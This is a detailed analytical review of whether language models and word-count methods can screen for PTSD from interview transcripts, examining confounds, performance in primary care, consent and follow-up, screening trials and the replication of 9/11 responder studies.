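Measured against diagnoses in the medical records, GPT-5's estimates had an AUC of 0.753 for PTSD, 0.694 for depression and 0.638 for anxiety. Three versions of the Llama prompt gave the same order, with AUCs of 0.733 to 0.741 for PTSD and 0.674 to 0.683 for depression. If the models mainly detected depression, the AUCs should have been higher for depression than for PTSD. But the gap for GPT-5 is only 0.059, and the paper reports no test of whether chance could explain it.

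GPT-5's AUC of 0.694 for depression is compatible with both a highly specific PTSD tool and one that responds partly to depression, because the two conditions often occur together. If half the responders with depression and 10% of the others had PTSD, a perfect PTSD test would flag those same proportions, giving an AUC of 0.70 for depression.

GPT-5's estimates had almost no correlation with alcohol problems (0.005), which the researchers count as further evidence that the estimates are specific to PTSD. This evidence would be more convincing if they had also reported how PCL scores correlated with alcohol problems. If PCL scores and alcohol problems were unrelated in this group, even a tool that detected only general distress might have shown no link.

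Kaliosis and colleagues' results largely address the concern about general distress but not the one about depression. A direct test would measure how well GPT-5 identifies PTSD among responders diagnosed with depression. The team could probably run this test, since the medical records contain both diagnoses. Chen and colleagues' data on six people are a very poor substitute for it.

Whether confusing depression with PTSD matters depends on how a clinic uses the tool. A family doctor might be glad to find undetected depression too, but many clinics already screen for it. A patient the software mislabels as having PTSD could also wait months for the wrong treatment.

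### Questions that give away the answer

An interviewer who suspects a problem asks more about it, so the questions can reveal the diagnosis. Burdisso and colleagues showed this for depression. On 35 interviews, a language model trained only on the questions from Ellie, the interviewer, reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for one trained only on the participants' answers. A different kind of model that combined questions and answers reached 0.90.

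Most of the useful questions came in the second half of the interviews, when Ellie asked about mental health. If people reported a past diagnosis, she asked how long ago it was and whether they still went to therapy. The language model scored 0.84 with only the second half of the questions, the same as with all of them, but 0.60 with only the first half.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same shortcut in other interviews. In an Italian collection, a model that read only the interviewer's words had an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for one that read only the participants'. On a separate set of Ellie's interviews, however, the same kind of model did worse with her words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68). All these results concern depression, but Ellie also asked about PTSD, so a PTSD tool could use the same shortcut.

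Chen and colleagues removed Ellie's words for this reason. That is better than leaving them in, but her questions still affected what people talked about. Watawana and colleagues quote an interview from a later collection in the same format, in which the interviewer asks about a PTSD diagnosis. The participant replies, "yes I have", then adds that it was almost two years ago and talks at length about therapy. Deleting the questions would leave most of that answer in the transcript.

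Kaliosis and colleagues had a cleaner design, because responders answered questions on a screen and nobody asked follow-ups. Some responders read the questions aloud, so the questions appear in their transcripts, but the wording of the questions did not depend on anyone's symptoms. In Son and colleagues' oral-history study, clinical staff led the interviews and could follow up on signs of distress. Son and colleagues did not test how much this affected their measures.

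### Patients who name their diagnosis

People can name their own diagnosis or treatment even when the questions are fixed, so studies that include many diagnosed patients may overstate how well a tool finds people whom doctors have missed. If responders mentioned their PTSD more often than their depression, that could also help explain why GPT-5's estimates matched recorded PTSD better than recorded depression.

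Researchers can test for this by hiding the telltale words and scoring the transcripts again. *MATCHA* (2026), a study of Chinese social media posts about several disorders, first hid the names of disorders, which caused most of the loss in performance, and then hid other clinical terms, which made little further difference. The losses were small, the largest being 0.043 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, 0.030 for autism and 0.018 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The models were predicting which online community a person belonged to, so these figures are weak evidence about diagnosis in a clinic, but the method would be easy to apply to PTSD interviews. Chen, Kaliosis, Son and their colleagues report no such test.

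### How much people say, and how they speak

Responders with more severe symptoms tended to talk more in the oral-history interviews, although the correlation of 0.22 was not significant. Word count could confound Son and colleagues' trait models, which partly depend on whether a word occurs at all. Someone who says 15,000 words in an hour will use more of the words in the model than someone who says 7,000, whatever their mood. Son and colleagues tested word count as a separate measure but did not adjust the other measures for it.

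Length could bias a large language model in the opposite direction. Patients who avoid talking about a trauma may give short answers with few signs of distress, so the model may miss their symptoms. Kaliosis and colleagues excluded recordings of fewer than 150 words, so their results leave out the people who said the least. The remaining recordings ranged from about one to 43 minutes, but the researchers do not report accuracy separately for short and long ones. They also revised the interview twice to encourage fuller answers, so length may partly depend on when someone took part.

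Education is a more specific concern for word length, but it probably can't explain the whole finding that people who used longer words improved more. To produce a correlation of −0.36 on its own, education would need correlations of about 0.6 in size with both word length and the slope of later symptoms. Weaker correlations could still explain part of the finding. If education correlated at 0.5 with word length and −0.3 with the slope, adjusting for it would shrink the result from −0.36 to −0.25, which might not be significant after correction for multiple tests.

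Similar problems could affect people who speak a minority dialect or a second language. People speaking a second language may use shorter, more familiar words and hesitate more often. In the oral-history study, using short words was associated with less improvement, and in the Paris study, people with PTSD hesitated more. A tool that relies on these markers could therefore mistake limited fluency for illness. Ethnicity could also be a confound in the same way as the police officers' vocabulary, because Latino responders outside the police have had higher rates of probable PTSD than their colleagues.

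The main studies can't settle these questions. Kaliosis and colleagues' participants were 92.6% male, and the paper does not report accuracy separately by race, education or first language. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews may not represent the range of cultural backgrounds and traumas among people with PTSD. Burdisso and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a gender bias in the same interviews inflated results for depression.

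To test whether a tool scores people of different races or languages consistently, researchers can compare its scores for people from different groups who have the same severity on a CAPS-5 interview. Adjusting for race or language in a regression would not be enough, because a tool could have the same correlation with PTSD in two groups and still score everyone in one of them ten points too high.

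### Transcription errors and brain injury

Automatic transcription adds errors of its own. Watawana and colleagues compared automatic transcripts of participants' speech with the transcripts supplied with the interviews and found a word error rate of 15.3%, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the supplied version. At that rate, a responder's recording of average length (698 words) would contain about 107 errors. In one of the automatic transcripts, the interviewer appears to ask, "Do you feel like they're possessive?" The participant answers that it is very useful, which suggests that the interviewer actually asked whether therapy was useful.

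Transcription errors spread evenly across patients would mostly make a tool less accurate. They become a confound if they are more common among some patients, such as those with strong accents or those who speak quietly because they are depressed. Son and colleagues used a human transcription service, and Chen and colleagues' interviews came with manual transcripts, so neither study faced the errors that a clinic using automatic software would. Kaliosis and colleagues did use automatic transcription, but they did not measure how errors affected the scores. An easy way to measure this would be to score a sample of recordings twice, once from automatic transcripts and once from manual ones.

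Brain injury is a particular concern for veterans and people hurt in crashes or assaults, because the same event can cause both a head injury and PTSD. CU Anschutz's *Study Finds Irritability Long After Concussions in Veterans Is Linked to PTSD* (2026) reports that lasting irritability in veterans who had had concussions was strongly associated with PTSD, and was also linked to chronic pain and hearing difficulties. Irritability counts towards a PTSD score whether or not PTSD caused it.

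A brain injury may also change how people talk. Themistocleous and Stark include traumatic brain injury among the conditions they study in *Automatic screening and characterization of patients with acquired neurological conditions from language*. In October 2026, Archote reported in *Can language patterns reveal mild brain injuries in veterans?* that three organisations in San Antonio had begun testing whether subtle changes in language could be a marker of mild brain injury. If such changes exist, a PTSD tool could wrongly count them as signs of PTSD, since hesitation and muddled accounts might point to either condition.

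The table lists a test for each of these confounds. Its last column covers only the PTSD studies by Son, Chen, Kaliosis and their colleagues, except where it mentions the preregistered models.

| Confound | Test that would rule it out | Has it been done? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Measure accuracy within each occupation | Partly: Son and colleagues adjusted for it in 75 people |
| Age and gender | Measure accuracy separately by age group and in women and men | Partly: the same study adjusted for both, with six women |
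| Marital status | Adjust for it in a large sample | Partly: the same study, in 75 people |
| Severity of the trauma | Compare people with similar exposure | Partly: the preregistered models did better than demographics and exposure |
| General distress | Adjust for a questionnaire on negative emotions | Yes: Kaliosis and colleagues, in 705 people |
| Depression | Among people with depression, separate those with and without PTSD | Barely: Chen and colleagues had about six people with depression but no PTSD |
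| Interviewer's questions | Ask everyone the same questions, or test a model on the questions alone | Partly: Kaliosis and colleagues used fixed questions |
| Naming a diagnosis or treatment | Hide those words and score again | No |
| Amount of speech | Adjust for word count and compare short and long recordings | No |
| Education | Adjust for years of education | No |
| Dialect, race and second languages | Compare scores between groups at the same CAPS-5 severity | No |
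| Transcription errors | Score human and automatic transcripts of the same recordings | No |
| Brain injury | Measure accuracy in people with and without a brain injury | No |

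## What the results would mean in a primary care clinic

No published study appears to have tested a transcript tool for PTSD on ordinary primary care patients. The Stony Brook studies come closest, but none of the responders in them was talking to a family doctor about a new complaint. Any estimate of how a tool would perform in a clinic therefore has to combine its accuracy in other settings with the share of clinic patients who have PTSD. Research on depression gives some idea of how far off that estimate might be.

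### Depression in recorded visits

The closest evidence from real visits concerns depression, not PTSD. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,108 recorded primary care visits. In 253 of them (23%), the patient counted as depressed on the PHQ-9, a nine-question questionnaire. Software using only the first 128 tokens of the patient's speech, roughly 100 words, reached an AUC of 0.675. Its AUPRC was 0.356, compared with about 0.23 for random scores.

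Ordinary visits therefore contain some signs of depression, even near the start, but an AUC of 0.675 is low for screening. If the scores of depressed and other patients follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with a specificity of 60% would detect about 65% of the depressed patients. PREVIA, the emergency department tool, detected 95% of the patients who later developed PTSD at about the same specificity.

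The software did better when it analysed both speakers. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues also found that doctors' language tended to mirror that of depressed patients. Some of this gain may be useless for finding missed cases, because a doctor who already knows about a patient's depression will probably talk about it, much as Ellie's questions revealed people's diagnoses.

Companies have also tested speech tools for depression. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Depression* (Mazur, 2025) assessed a product from Kintsugi, which also ran the study. The tool had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%, according to Medical Economics (2025), but it analyses vocal patterns, so the result is weak evidence about screening from transcripts. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested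 a model that uses both words and sound. The test took place in real case management at a large American health organisation, not in doctor's appointments.

### How common PTSD is among patients

Across 41 studies of primary care patients, the median share with current PTSD was 12.5% (11.1% among civilians and 24.5% among veterans). The share ranged from 2% to 39% in the studies that Greene and colleagues reviewed, largely because some groups of patients had been through much more trauma than others. No single figure will suit every clinic, but 10% is a reasonable round number for civilians.

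A clinic gains little from software that finds patients it already knows have PTSD, so the prevalence that matters for screening is the lower rate among its other patients. *Prevalence of posttraumatic stress disorder in Veterans Affairs primary care clinics* reports that providers had identified 46.5% of the patients with PTSD, including 78.0% of those who used mental health services but only 17.8% of those who did not. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with PTSD, and its doctors know about 46. If it screens the other 954, only 54 of them (5.7%) have PTSD, compared with 10% of all its patients.

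### What would happen to 1,000 patients

In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have PTSD, a transcript tool with PREVIA's sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 60% would flag 95 of the patients with PTSD and 360 of the 900 without it. Only 21% of the 455 flagged patients would have PTSD. PREVIA predicts later PTSD, so its figures serve here only as an example of a tool that misses few cases and raises many false alarms. If 5% of the clinic's patients had PTSD, the tool would flag about 428 patients, and only 11% of them would have it. Precision was 50% in the original study because 30% of the group developed PTSD.

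The table compares this with using the PC-PTSD-5 questionnaire alone and with giving the questionnaire only to patients the tool flags. It assumes 1,000 patients, a prevalence of 10%, and the questionnaire accuracy that Bovin and colleagues found in veterans.

| Method | Flagged | Flagged with PTSD | Missed | Positive predictive value | The same at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript tool | 455 | 95 | 5 | 21% | 11% |
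| PC-PTSD-5, cut-off 3 | 270 | 90 | 10 | 33% | 19% |
| PC-PTSD-5, cut-off 4 | 159 | 78 | 22 | 49% | 31% |
| Tool, then PC-PTSD-5 (cut-off 3), unrelated errors | 158 | 86 | 14 | 54% | 36% |
| Tool, then PC-PTSD-5 (cut-off 3), overlapping errors | 226 | 86 | 14 | 38% | 22% |

At a cut-off of three, the questionnaire misses five more patients than the tool but raises 180 fewer false alarms. If every flagged patient had a CAPS-5 interview of 45 to 60 minutes, the tool would lead to 341 to 455 hours of interviews, compared with 203 to 270 for the questionnaire.

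The fourth row shows the best result for the sequence, and it assumes that the tool and the questionnaire make unrelated mistakes, so that the questionnaire would rule out 80% of the 360 false alarms. Both would probably wrongly flag many of the same people, especially those with depression. Tiet and Tiet found that the PC-PTSD-5 wrongly flagged 39% of depressed patients without PTSD. The last row applies that rate to all the tool's false alarms, which leaves 140.

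Whether the software is worth adding depends on which of these rows is closer to the truth. In both rows, the sequence finds about eight more cases than raising the questionnaire's cut-off to four. It does so with no extra false alarms if the errors are unrelated, but with about 59 more if they overlap. Nobody has measured the overlap. The sequence would also spare 545 patients the questionnaire, but that is a small saving because the form has only five questions.

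### Why the accuracy itself could change

These calculations assume that a tool would be as accurate in a clinic as it was in a study. But sensitivity and specificity depend on what the people with and without PTSD are like. Tiet and Tiet's results show how much this matters even for a questionnaire that stays exactly the same. The PC-PTSD-5 cleared 88% of patients who had neither PTSD nor depression, but 61% of those who had depression alone. Judging by their percentages, about 14% of the patients without PTSD were depressed, which gives the overall specificity of about 84%. In a clinic where 30% of them were depressed, it would be:

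0.30 × 61% + 0.70 × 88% = 80%

Patients with drug problems would lower it in the same way, since specificity among them was only 60%.

The studies of transcript tools mostly involved groups that were easier to define than a clinic's patients. Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues used Ellie's interviews, which came from people with PTSD, depression or both and from controls of similar age and sex, according to *Detecting Presence of PTSD Using Sentiment Analysis From Text Data*. Quillivic and colleagues studied people in Paris who came from similar backgrounds and answered identical questions. A family doctor's patients are more varied. Some are grieving, in pain or drinking too much, and the doctor asks each of them different questions.

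Some differences between clinic patients and study participants could make the software more accurate in a clinic, since many clinic patients have hardly any symptoms and should be easy to rule out. PREVIA's specificity of 60% was measured in people who had been injured within the past day, many of whom probably sounded shaken whether or not they later developed PTSD. Specificity might be higher in patients who come in about their blood pressure, in which case the table overstates the number of false alarms.

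Sensitivity is more likely to fall. The cases that doctors miss are probably milder on average than those in studies, harder to separate from other conditions, and less likely to come up in conversation. If a patient says nothing related to PTSD, the software has nothing to detect and would flag that person about as often as someone without the disorder, which is 40% of the time with the figures above. If half the patients with PTSD said nothing relevant during the visit, sensitivity would fall to the average of 95% and 40%, or 67.5%. The tool would then find about 68 of the 100 cases instead of 95, and 16% of the patients it flagged would have PTSD.

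The number of patients who would stay silent is unknown, but figures on anxiety suggest it could be high. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Anxiety Disorders in Adults* (2023) cites a study of primary care patients with generalised anxiety disorder, in which only 13.3% gave anxiety as their main complaint. More came about physical problems (47.8%), pain (34.7%) or poor sleep (32.5%). PTSD could be even less visible, because avoidance is one of its symptoms. An article on missed PTSD in the *Journal of Family Practice* (2017) opens with a 47-year-old man who had come back to his clinic about a burning pain in his stomach. At earlier visits he had worried about a sexually transmitted disease, and reassurance had not helped.

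NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, suggests that doctors consider asking people who keep returning with unexplained physical symptoms whether they have been through a trauma, and giving specific examples of traumatic events. The answers would give a transcript tool something to analyse, but a doctor who is already asking about trauma could simply use the PC-PTSD-5.

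### Whether 200 words are enough

Son and colleagues suggest that their methods could work in routine clinical interviews conducted by staff with no mental health training. Their interviews lasted an hour, but they write that interactions "as brief as 5 min (e.g. 200 words)" can give reliable scores. Their source for this is a 2016 paper by Kern and colleagues on methods for analysing social media language.

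Reliable scores from social media posts are weak evidence that the screening would work in a clinic. A reliable score is consistent, but it may not measure PTSD. Social media posts are also a different kind of sample, because they may cover months of someone's life, while 200 consecutive words at an appointment may all be about a knee problem.

Short samples are also much noisier, and for word counts the size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose "I" words make up 5% of what people say on average, and that people's true shares have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. In a sample of 200 words, chance alone would give each person's measured share a typical error of:

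√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015

In a 200-word sample, the chance error in a person's rate of "I" words would be 1.5 percentage points, as large as the real differences between people. In the median oral-history interview, with 10,254 words, it would be only 0.2 points. If the responders had said 200 words each, the correlation of 0.31 between "I" words and PTSD severity would have shrunk to about 0.22. The loss could be greater, because people often repeat "I" soon after saying it, which makes the rate in a short sample less reliable.

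A large language model depends less on length, because a single sentence such as "I haven't slept properly since the crash" can be more informative than hundreds of pronouns. But the patient may not say such a sentence in the time available. Kaliosis and colleagues' responders averaged 698 words, but they didn't share the time with a doctor, and some of the questions prompted them to talk about trauma. The depression study comes closest to testing the claim, and its result with about 100 words was better than chance but weak. Researchers could test PTSD screening from 200 words with little effort by cutting their existing transcripts to that length and scoring them again.

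### Consent and follow-up

Software that writes doctors' notes has made recordings of visits more common, and Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues argue that these recordings could support existing screening with little extra burden. But a patient who lets a clinic record a visit for the notes has not agreed to a psychiatric assessment. A patient talking about back pain cannot tell which remarks will raise their PTSD score, whereas on the PC-PTSD-5 they can see what the questions are about and leave them blank.

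A clinic should therefore ask for consent separately, and some patients will refuse. Those who avoid thinking about a trauma, or who fear losing their job over a diagnosis, have more reason than most to refuse, and they are among the people screening is supposed to find. The best evidence on this is mildly reassuring and comes from a British trial of mental health screening for soldiers. After completing a computerised questionnaire, 35% of the soldiers declined to see advice based on their answers. But 83% of those who screened positive for PTSD chose to see it, compared with 64% of those with no probable disorder. These soldiers had already agreed to answer direct questions, so the result doesn't show how patients would feel about software analysing their conversation with a doctor.

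Someone also has to act on each flag. If the score is ready only after the patient has left, staff must phone someone who came in about an unrelated problem, such as a sore throat, and raise the possibility of PTSD. NICE makes family doctors responsible for the first assessment of patients with significant PTSD symptoms, including whether they need emergency care. It recommends trauma-focused therapy, which typically takes 8 to 12 sessions. Treating the 95 patients with PTSD in the example would therefore take about 760 to 1,140 sessions, in addition to the interviews needed to distinguish them from the 360 false alarms. The staff Valentine and colleagues interviewed already saw therapists' lack of time as a major barrier.

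The USPSTF lists unnecessary referrals, overdiagnosis, unnecessary treatment, labelling and stigma as possible harms of false alarms in anxiety screening. Most of the 360 patients would probably face only a worrying phone call and an hour's interview. The harm would be greater for anyone whose doctor skipped the interview and treated the flag as a diagnosis. When a patient has both PTSD and depression, NICE advises doctors to usually treat the PTSD first, because the depression often improves as a result. A false PTSD diagnosis could therefore delay a depressed patient's treatment for depression.

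Missed cases are harder to see. On the original figures, the tool misses only five patients with PTSD, but if half of the patients with PTSD say nothing relevant, it misses about 32. Most of these patients would be no worse off than they are now, but some could be harmed if a doctor who had begun to suspect PTSD stopped asking about it after a negative result.

### Whether screening improves outcomes

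Finding more cases is useful only if patients get better as a result, and no trial appears to have shown this for PTSD screening of any kind. The most direct test is a trial by Rona, Burdett and colleagues, *Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking*, which randomly assigned 434 platoons of British soldiers (10,190 people) after tours in Afghanistan. All participants filled in the same computerised questionnaires 6 to 12 weeks after returning. Those who answered yes at least twice on a four-question version of the PC-PTSD went on to the PCL-C. In the screening group, the computer then gave advice based on the results, suggesting a welfare officer to people who scored 40 to 49 on the PCL-C and a medical officer to those who scored 50 or more. The control group got only general advice about where to find help.

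Between 10 and 24 months later, the two groups had similar rates of PTSD. The odds ratio was 0.92 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.14), where 1 means no difference. Soldiers in the screening group were no more likely to have sought help (odds ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.08). The interval for PTSD does not rule out a modest benefit, and only about 62% of each group completed the follow-up.

This trial tested screening followed by advice. Nobody booked appointments for the soldiers who screened positive, and a clinic that did so might get better results. The control group had also answered questions about their symptoms, which may have prompted some of them to seek help. But a busy clinic that responds to a software flag with a leaflet or an automatic message would be doing much the same as the trial and could expect similar results.

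Trials of screening for anxiety in primary care have been no more encouraging. USPSTF found two, with 918 patients in total, and screening did not improve symptoms in either after 13 to 22 weeks. The task force still recommended screening adults aged 64 or younger, reasoning that short questionnaires detect anxiety accurately and that treatment works. A similar argument for PTSD would be plausible with the PC-PTSD-5, but it is weaker for a transcript tool, whose accuracy in primary care is unknown. The evidence that treatment works is also weaker for PTSD when family doctors are involved in the care. Gehringer, Freytag and colleagues (2020), in *Psychological interventions for posttraumatic stress disorder involving primary care physicians*, found four trials of such treatment, which together showed no short-term effect and a small long-term one.

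Guidelines differ on whom to screen. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening all adults for depression, according to its *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), but its review of anxiety disorders did not cover PTSD. The Department of Defense's *Screening for PTSD* describes yearly screening as mandatory in the department's primary care clinics, and the Department of Veterans Affairs also requires the PC-PTSD-5. The two departments' joint 2023 guideline is more cautious. It suggests the PC-PTSD-5 for screening and a structured interview for diagnosis, but rates both suggestions as weak, as quoted in Guideline Central's *Management of PostTraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (2023). These suggestions concern which instrument to use, not whether to screen. According to NEJM, the guideline's writers believe it can also apply to civilians.

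Research on universal PTSD screening has long left open whether it helps patients. *Screening for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) in Primary Care* (Spoont, Arbisi and colleagues, 2013), a review commissioned by the Department of Veterans Affairs, covered how practical and accurate the questionnaires were but not whether patients benefited. Sonis (2013), in *PTSD in Primary Care*, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend screening everyone. He advised doctors instead to stay alert to PTSD in people with known trauma, other psychiatric disorders, irritable bowel syndrome, chronic pain or many physical symptoms.

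NICE also favours a narrower approach. It suggests considering a brief, validated questionnaire for people at high risk of PTSD one month after a major disaster, and for refugees and asylum seekers at high risk. NICE reviewed the guideline in April 2025 and found no new evidence that would change its recommendations. Any screening test, including a transcript tool, produces a larger share of correct flags when PTSD is more common in the group screened. If 24.5% of the people screened had PTSD, as in the median study of veterans, 44% of those flagged by the example tool would have it, about twice the share in the civilian clinic.

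## Independent confirmation before clinical use

Son and colleagues end their oral-history paper by cautioning that the language patterns they found "may require independent confirmations" from other groups of 9/11 responders and from people with other kinds of trauma before anyone applies them to PTSD treatment. More than five years later, all four of their main markers still seem to lack that confirmation. Newer tools have gone through stricter tests, but mostly on members of the same health programme.

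### The four markers since 2021

The broadest check is the meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues, which covers 12 studies and 5,706 people. That total is misleading because 5,048 of those people come from one study of stressful events during the COVID-19 pandemic, which contributed only to the results for anger and negative emotion words. The samples for the 9/11 markers are very small and include the 75 oral-history responders themselves.

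Yu and colleagues report odds ratios, but these look like correlations on another scale. For anger words, in 5,076 people, the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.11 to 1.17. Taking natural logarithms gives 0.10 to 0.16, which is almost exactly as wide as the interval for a correlation in a group of that size. If this reading is right, the logarithm of each odds ratio is roughly a correlation, and the two sets of results can be compared.

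| Marker | Finding in the oral histories | Pooled link with PTSD symptoms | People pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" words | More severe symptoms now (0.31) | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.34) | 257 |
| "We" words | Later improvement (−0.36) | −0.07 (−0.24 to 0.13) | 103 |
| Anxious language | Later worsening (0.30) | −0.15 (−0.58 to 0.29) | 123 |
| Word length | Later improvement with longer words (−0.35) | Not pooled | None |

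For "I" words, the pooled result is weaker than the original and not statistically significant. Without the 9/11 responders, the other three studies would average roughly 0.09. The interval still includes the original estimate of 0.31, so that finding could be right, but other researchers' data offer little support for it.

The meta-analysis supports the oral-history study's finding that "we" words are only weakly related to current PTSD, but it doesn't test the claim about recovery. In the oral histories, "we" words had almost no link with current symptoms (−0.05) and a clear link with later improvement (−0.36). The meta-analysis must have used the first figure, because its two studies agreed closely. If it had used −0.36, the other study would have needed a strong result in the opposite direction to bring the average to −0.07. The weak average is therefore not a failed replication of the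 link with improvement.

The pool for anxious language also appears to combine counts of anxiety words with a trait model's score, which is a different measure, and the studies disagreed widely. It is unclear how well the trait model measures anxiety. When Oltmanns and colleagues applied models of the same kind to responders' voicemails, the anxiety score correlated at only 0.18 with an anxiety questionnaire, compared with 0.24 with a questionnaire on depressive tendencies and 0.30 with one on stress. These results make it harder to accept the conclusion from the oral histories that anxiety, rather than depression, makes PTSD worse.

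Testing the three claims about later change would take a larger group than the original. If the true correlations are about 0.2, a study needs to follow about 194 people for several years to have an 80% chance of detecting any one of them. The Stony Brook programme may already have suitable data, because it has recorded interviews with 1,437 responders who come back for regular check-ups. Counting "we" words and measuring word length in those transcripts would take little work. A clear failure there would save other researchers from running a new study, though a success wouldn't count as independent confirmation.

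### Markers that change direction

Yu and colleagues find that symptoms are significantly linked to the use of words about death (about 0.28 on the same scale) and to the number of words people say (about 0.18). They call both reliable indicators for rapid screening, but even the stronger one would account for only about 8% of the variance in symptoms, which is far too little for screening.

Death words have also been linked to better outcomes in one setting and worse outcomes in another. In *Linguistic predictors of response to internet-based written CBT for PTSD symptoms*, Leska, Schreiber and colleagues studied 35 recovery workers and survivors of the 9/11 attacks who completed a course of written therapy. Those who used more death words when writing their life stories improved more. They cite an earlier study of 45 women in therapy after an assault, in which women who used more death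 words functioned worse at the end of treatment. Writing about death may be a sign that someone is facing the memory, or only that the event was terrible.

Words such as "because" and "know" are also inconsistent predictors of symptoms. Assault survivors who used more of them had fewer symptoms six months later. But among students who wrote about how they first heard of the 9/11 attacks, those who used more of them had worse symptoms after five months, according to Leska and colleagues. A tool trained on either group would make systematic errors in the other.

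The therapy study needs the same caution. Four word categories together explained 59% of the variance in improvement, an unusually large share. But the researchers had no hypotheses in advance and chose the categories from a long list using data from 35 people. A formula built that way nearly always does worse on new people.

### The study of rescue workers with chronic PTSD

*Linguistic Markers of Chronic PTSD*, a 2021 conference abstract from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, comes closest to a test in another group of 9/11 responders. Clinicians used the CAPS-5 to identify ten responders with chronic PTSD and ten who had never had a psychiatric disorder despite severe exposure. All 20 described their experience of the attacks and the recovery work. Interviewers could only ask whether the responders had anything more to say, which left little chance to steer them towards symptoms.

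Responders with PTSD used more words about the body and about feeling or touch, and fewer "affiliation" words such as "friend" and "ally". The affiliation result resembles the finding on "we" words, but it concerns who had PTSD at the time, not who later recovered. The abstract reports no result for "I" words, "we" words, anxious language or word length, so it confirms none of the four markers.

Its own findings are fragile too. The differences were very large, from 1.3 to 2.0 standard deviations, but with ten people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The groups were also far apart, with average CAPS-5 scores of 30.7 and 1.4, whereas a clinic has to assess people across the whole range in between.

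How the researchers chose their categories is a bigger concern. They first kept the 19 categories that differed between the groups at p < 0.20. The word-counting program LIWC has more than 80 categories, so if they tested all of them, about 16 would pass by chance. This figure is rough because the categories overlap, but 19 is not many more than 16.

#### Whether it was a different cohort

The Mount Sinai team was different, and its 20 participants almost certainly were too, but they came from the same wider group, the World Trade Center Health Program's general responder cohort. *The World Trade Center Exposome and Health Effects* reports that seven clinical centres monitor this cohort. Stony Brook, one of the seven, follows more than 8,000 of the roughly 33,000 members, according to *Handgrip Strength of World Trade Center (WTC) Responders*.

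The abstract of the Mount Sinai study doesn't name the clinics its participants attended, so some could have been Stony Brook patients, but overlap with the 75 oral-history responders is unlikely. If both studies had drawn people at random from the cohort, the expected number of people in both would be 20 × 75 / 33,000, or about 0.05. Volunteers for one study are more likely to volunteer for another, which raises that figure somewhat. A larger version of the Mount Sinai study could therefore provide a test by a separate team, though its participants would have been through the same disaster as the oral-history responders.

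### Why the Stony Brook studies are not independent

Oltmanns and colleagues call their voicemail study a "truly independent replication" of past research. This is fair in one sense, because the models came from earlier work on Facebook posts, and the responders who left voicemails were a different group from those who gave oral histories. But the voicemail study is not independent of the oral-history study. Six of the oral-history study's seven authors also worked on the voicemail study, and both teams recruited from the same clinic and used the same transcription service, analysis software and family of models.

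A second result from the same place adds less than a result from somewhere else, because shared methods can carry a mistake from one study to the next. For example, if police officers on Long Island talk about stress in a way that the models misread as depression, the error would appear in both studies, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The same researchers would also tend to choose the same outcomes and adjustments.

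The voicemail study is best read as extending the evidence to everyday speech and a wider range of health problems. It supports the claim that language scores are associated with symptoms in this population, but not that they predict worsening PTSD. Only two scores predicted a change in health. The anger score predicted a change in depression, and the openness score predicted a change in acid reflux. Both barely correlated with questionnaires on the same traits (0.05 and 0.08), so they probably did not measure anger and openness in these responders.

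### Stages of testing

Confirmation can come in stages, each exposing a kind of failure that the previous one would miss. The easiest is a held-out test, in which researchers set aside some people from the original group and use their data only at the end. This can show that a tool has memorised its training data, but not that it relies on something peculiar to the clinic, because everyone in the test comes from that clinic.

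The next test is to score a later sample from the same place with a finished tool. The preregistered Stony Brook models passed this test in 346 new responders, but the new group was very similar to the old one. *WhiSPA* (2025), a paper on a speech model that uses what appear to be the same two groups, describes both as averaging 58 years old, with 93% men in the first and 91% in the second. A later sample like this shows that a result wasn't luck, but not that it will hold in other groups or settings.

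Testing a tool at a new site changes the staff, microphones, questions and mix of patients all at once. No published study appears to have tested a PTSD transcript tool this way with the prompt, model and cut-off all fixed beforehand. One reason may be the clinician time required. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 6 percentage points, researchers need about 96 people with PTSD. If 10% of patients have it, that means CAPS-5 interviews with about 960 people, which would take clinicians 720 to 960 hours. Researchers could reduce this by interviewing everyone who screens positive on a questionnaire and only a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results.

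A tool meant for general practice also has to work for people with other traumas and backgrounds. Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that the large language models they prompted may carry over to other traumas because the models had no extra training on trauma data, so their estimates may rely on more general signs of PTSD. This is plausible, but the researchers compared many prompts on 9/11 responders, and one of the best described the study's setting to the model. It is not yet known whether the same prompt works for refugees or survivors of domestic violence, but researchers could find out by testing it on a few hundred interviews.

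All of these tests measure accuracy, but only a trial can show whether using the tool leads to better care. The natural design would randomly assign whole clinics to use the software or carry on as usual, then compare patients' symptoms some months later. It should include a third group of clinics that give everyone the PC-PTSD-5, the cheaper alternative. The British trial of screening soldiers found no benefit, which shows why accuracy alone is not enough.

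### An algorithm that did go to a second site

In 2020, Katharina Schultebraucks and colleagues published an algorithm built to predict lasting PTSD symptoms in emergency department patients. It used 70 pieces of clinical information, such as blood tests and blood pressure, and a brief assessment of each patient's immediate stress, but did not analyse language. The team developed it with 377 trauma survivors in Atlanta and tested it at a second site, with 221 survivors in New York City, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Algorithm Predicts Risk for PTSD After Traumatic Injury*.

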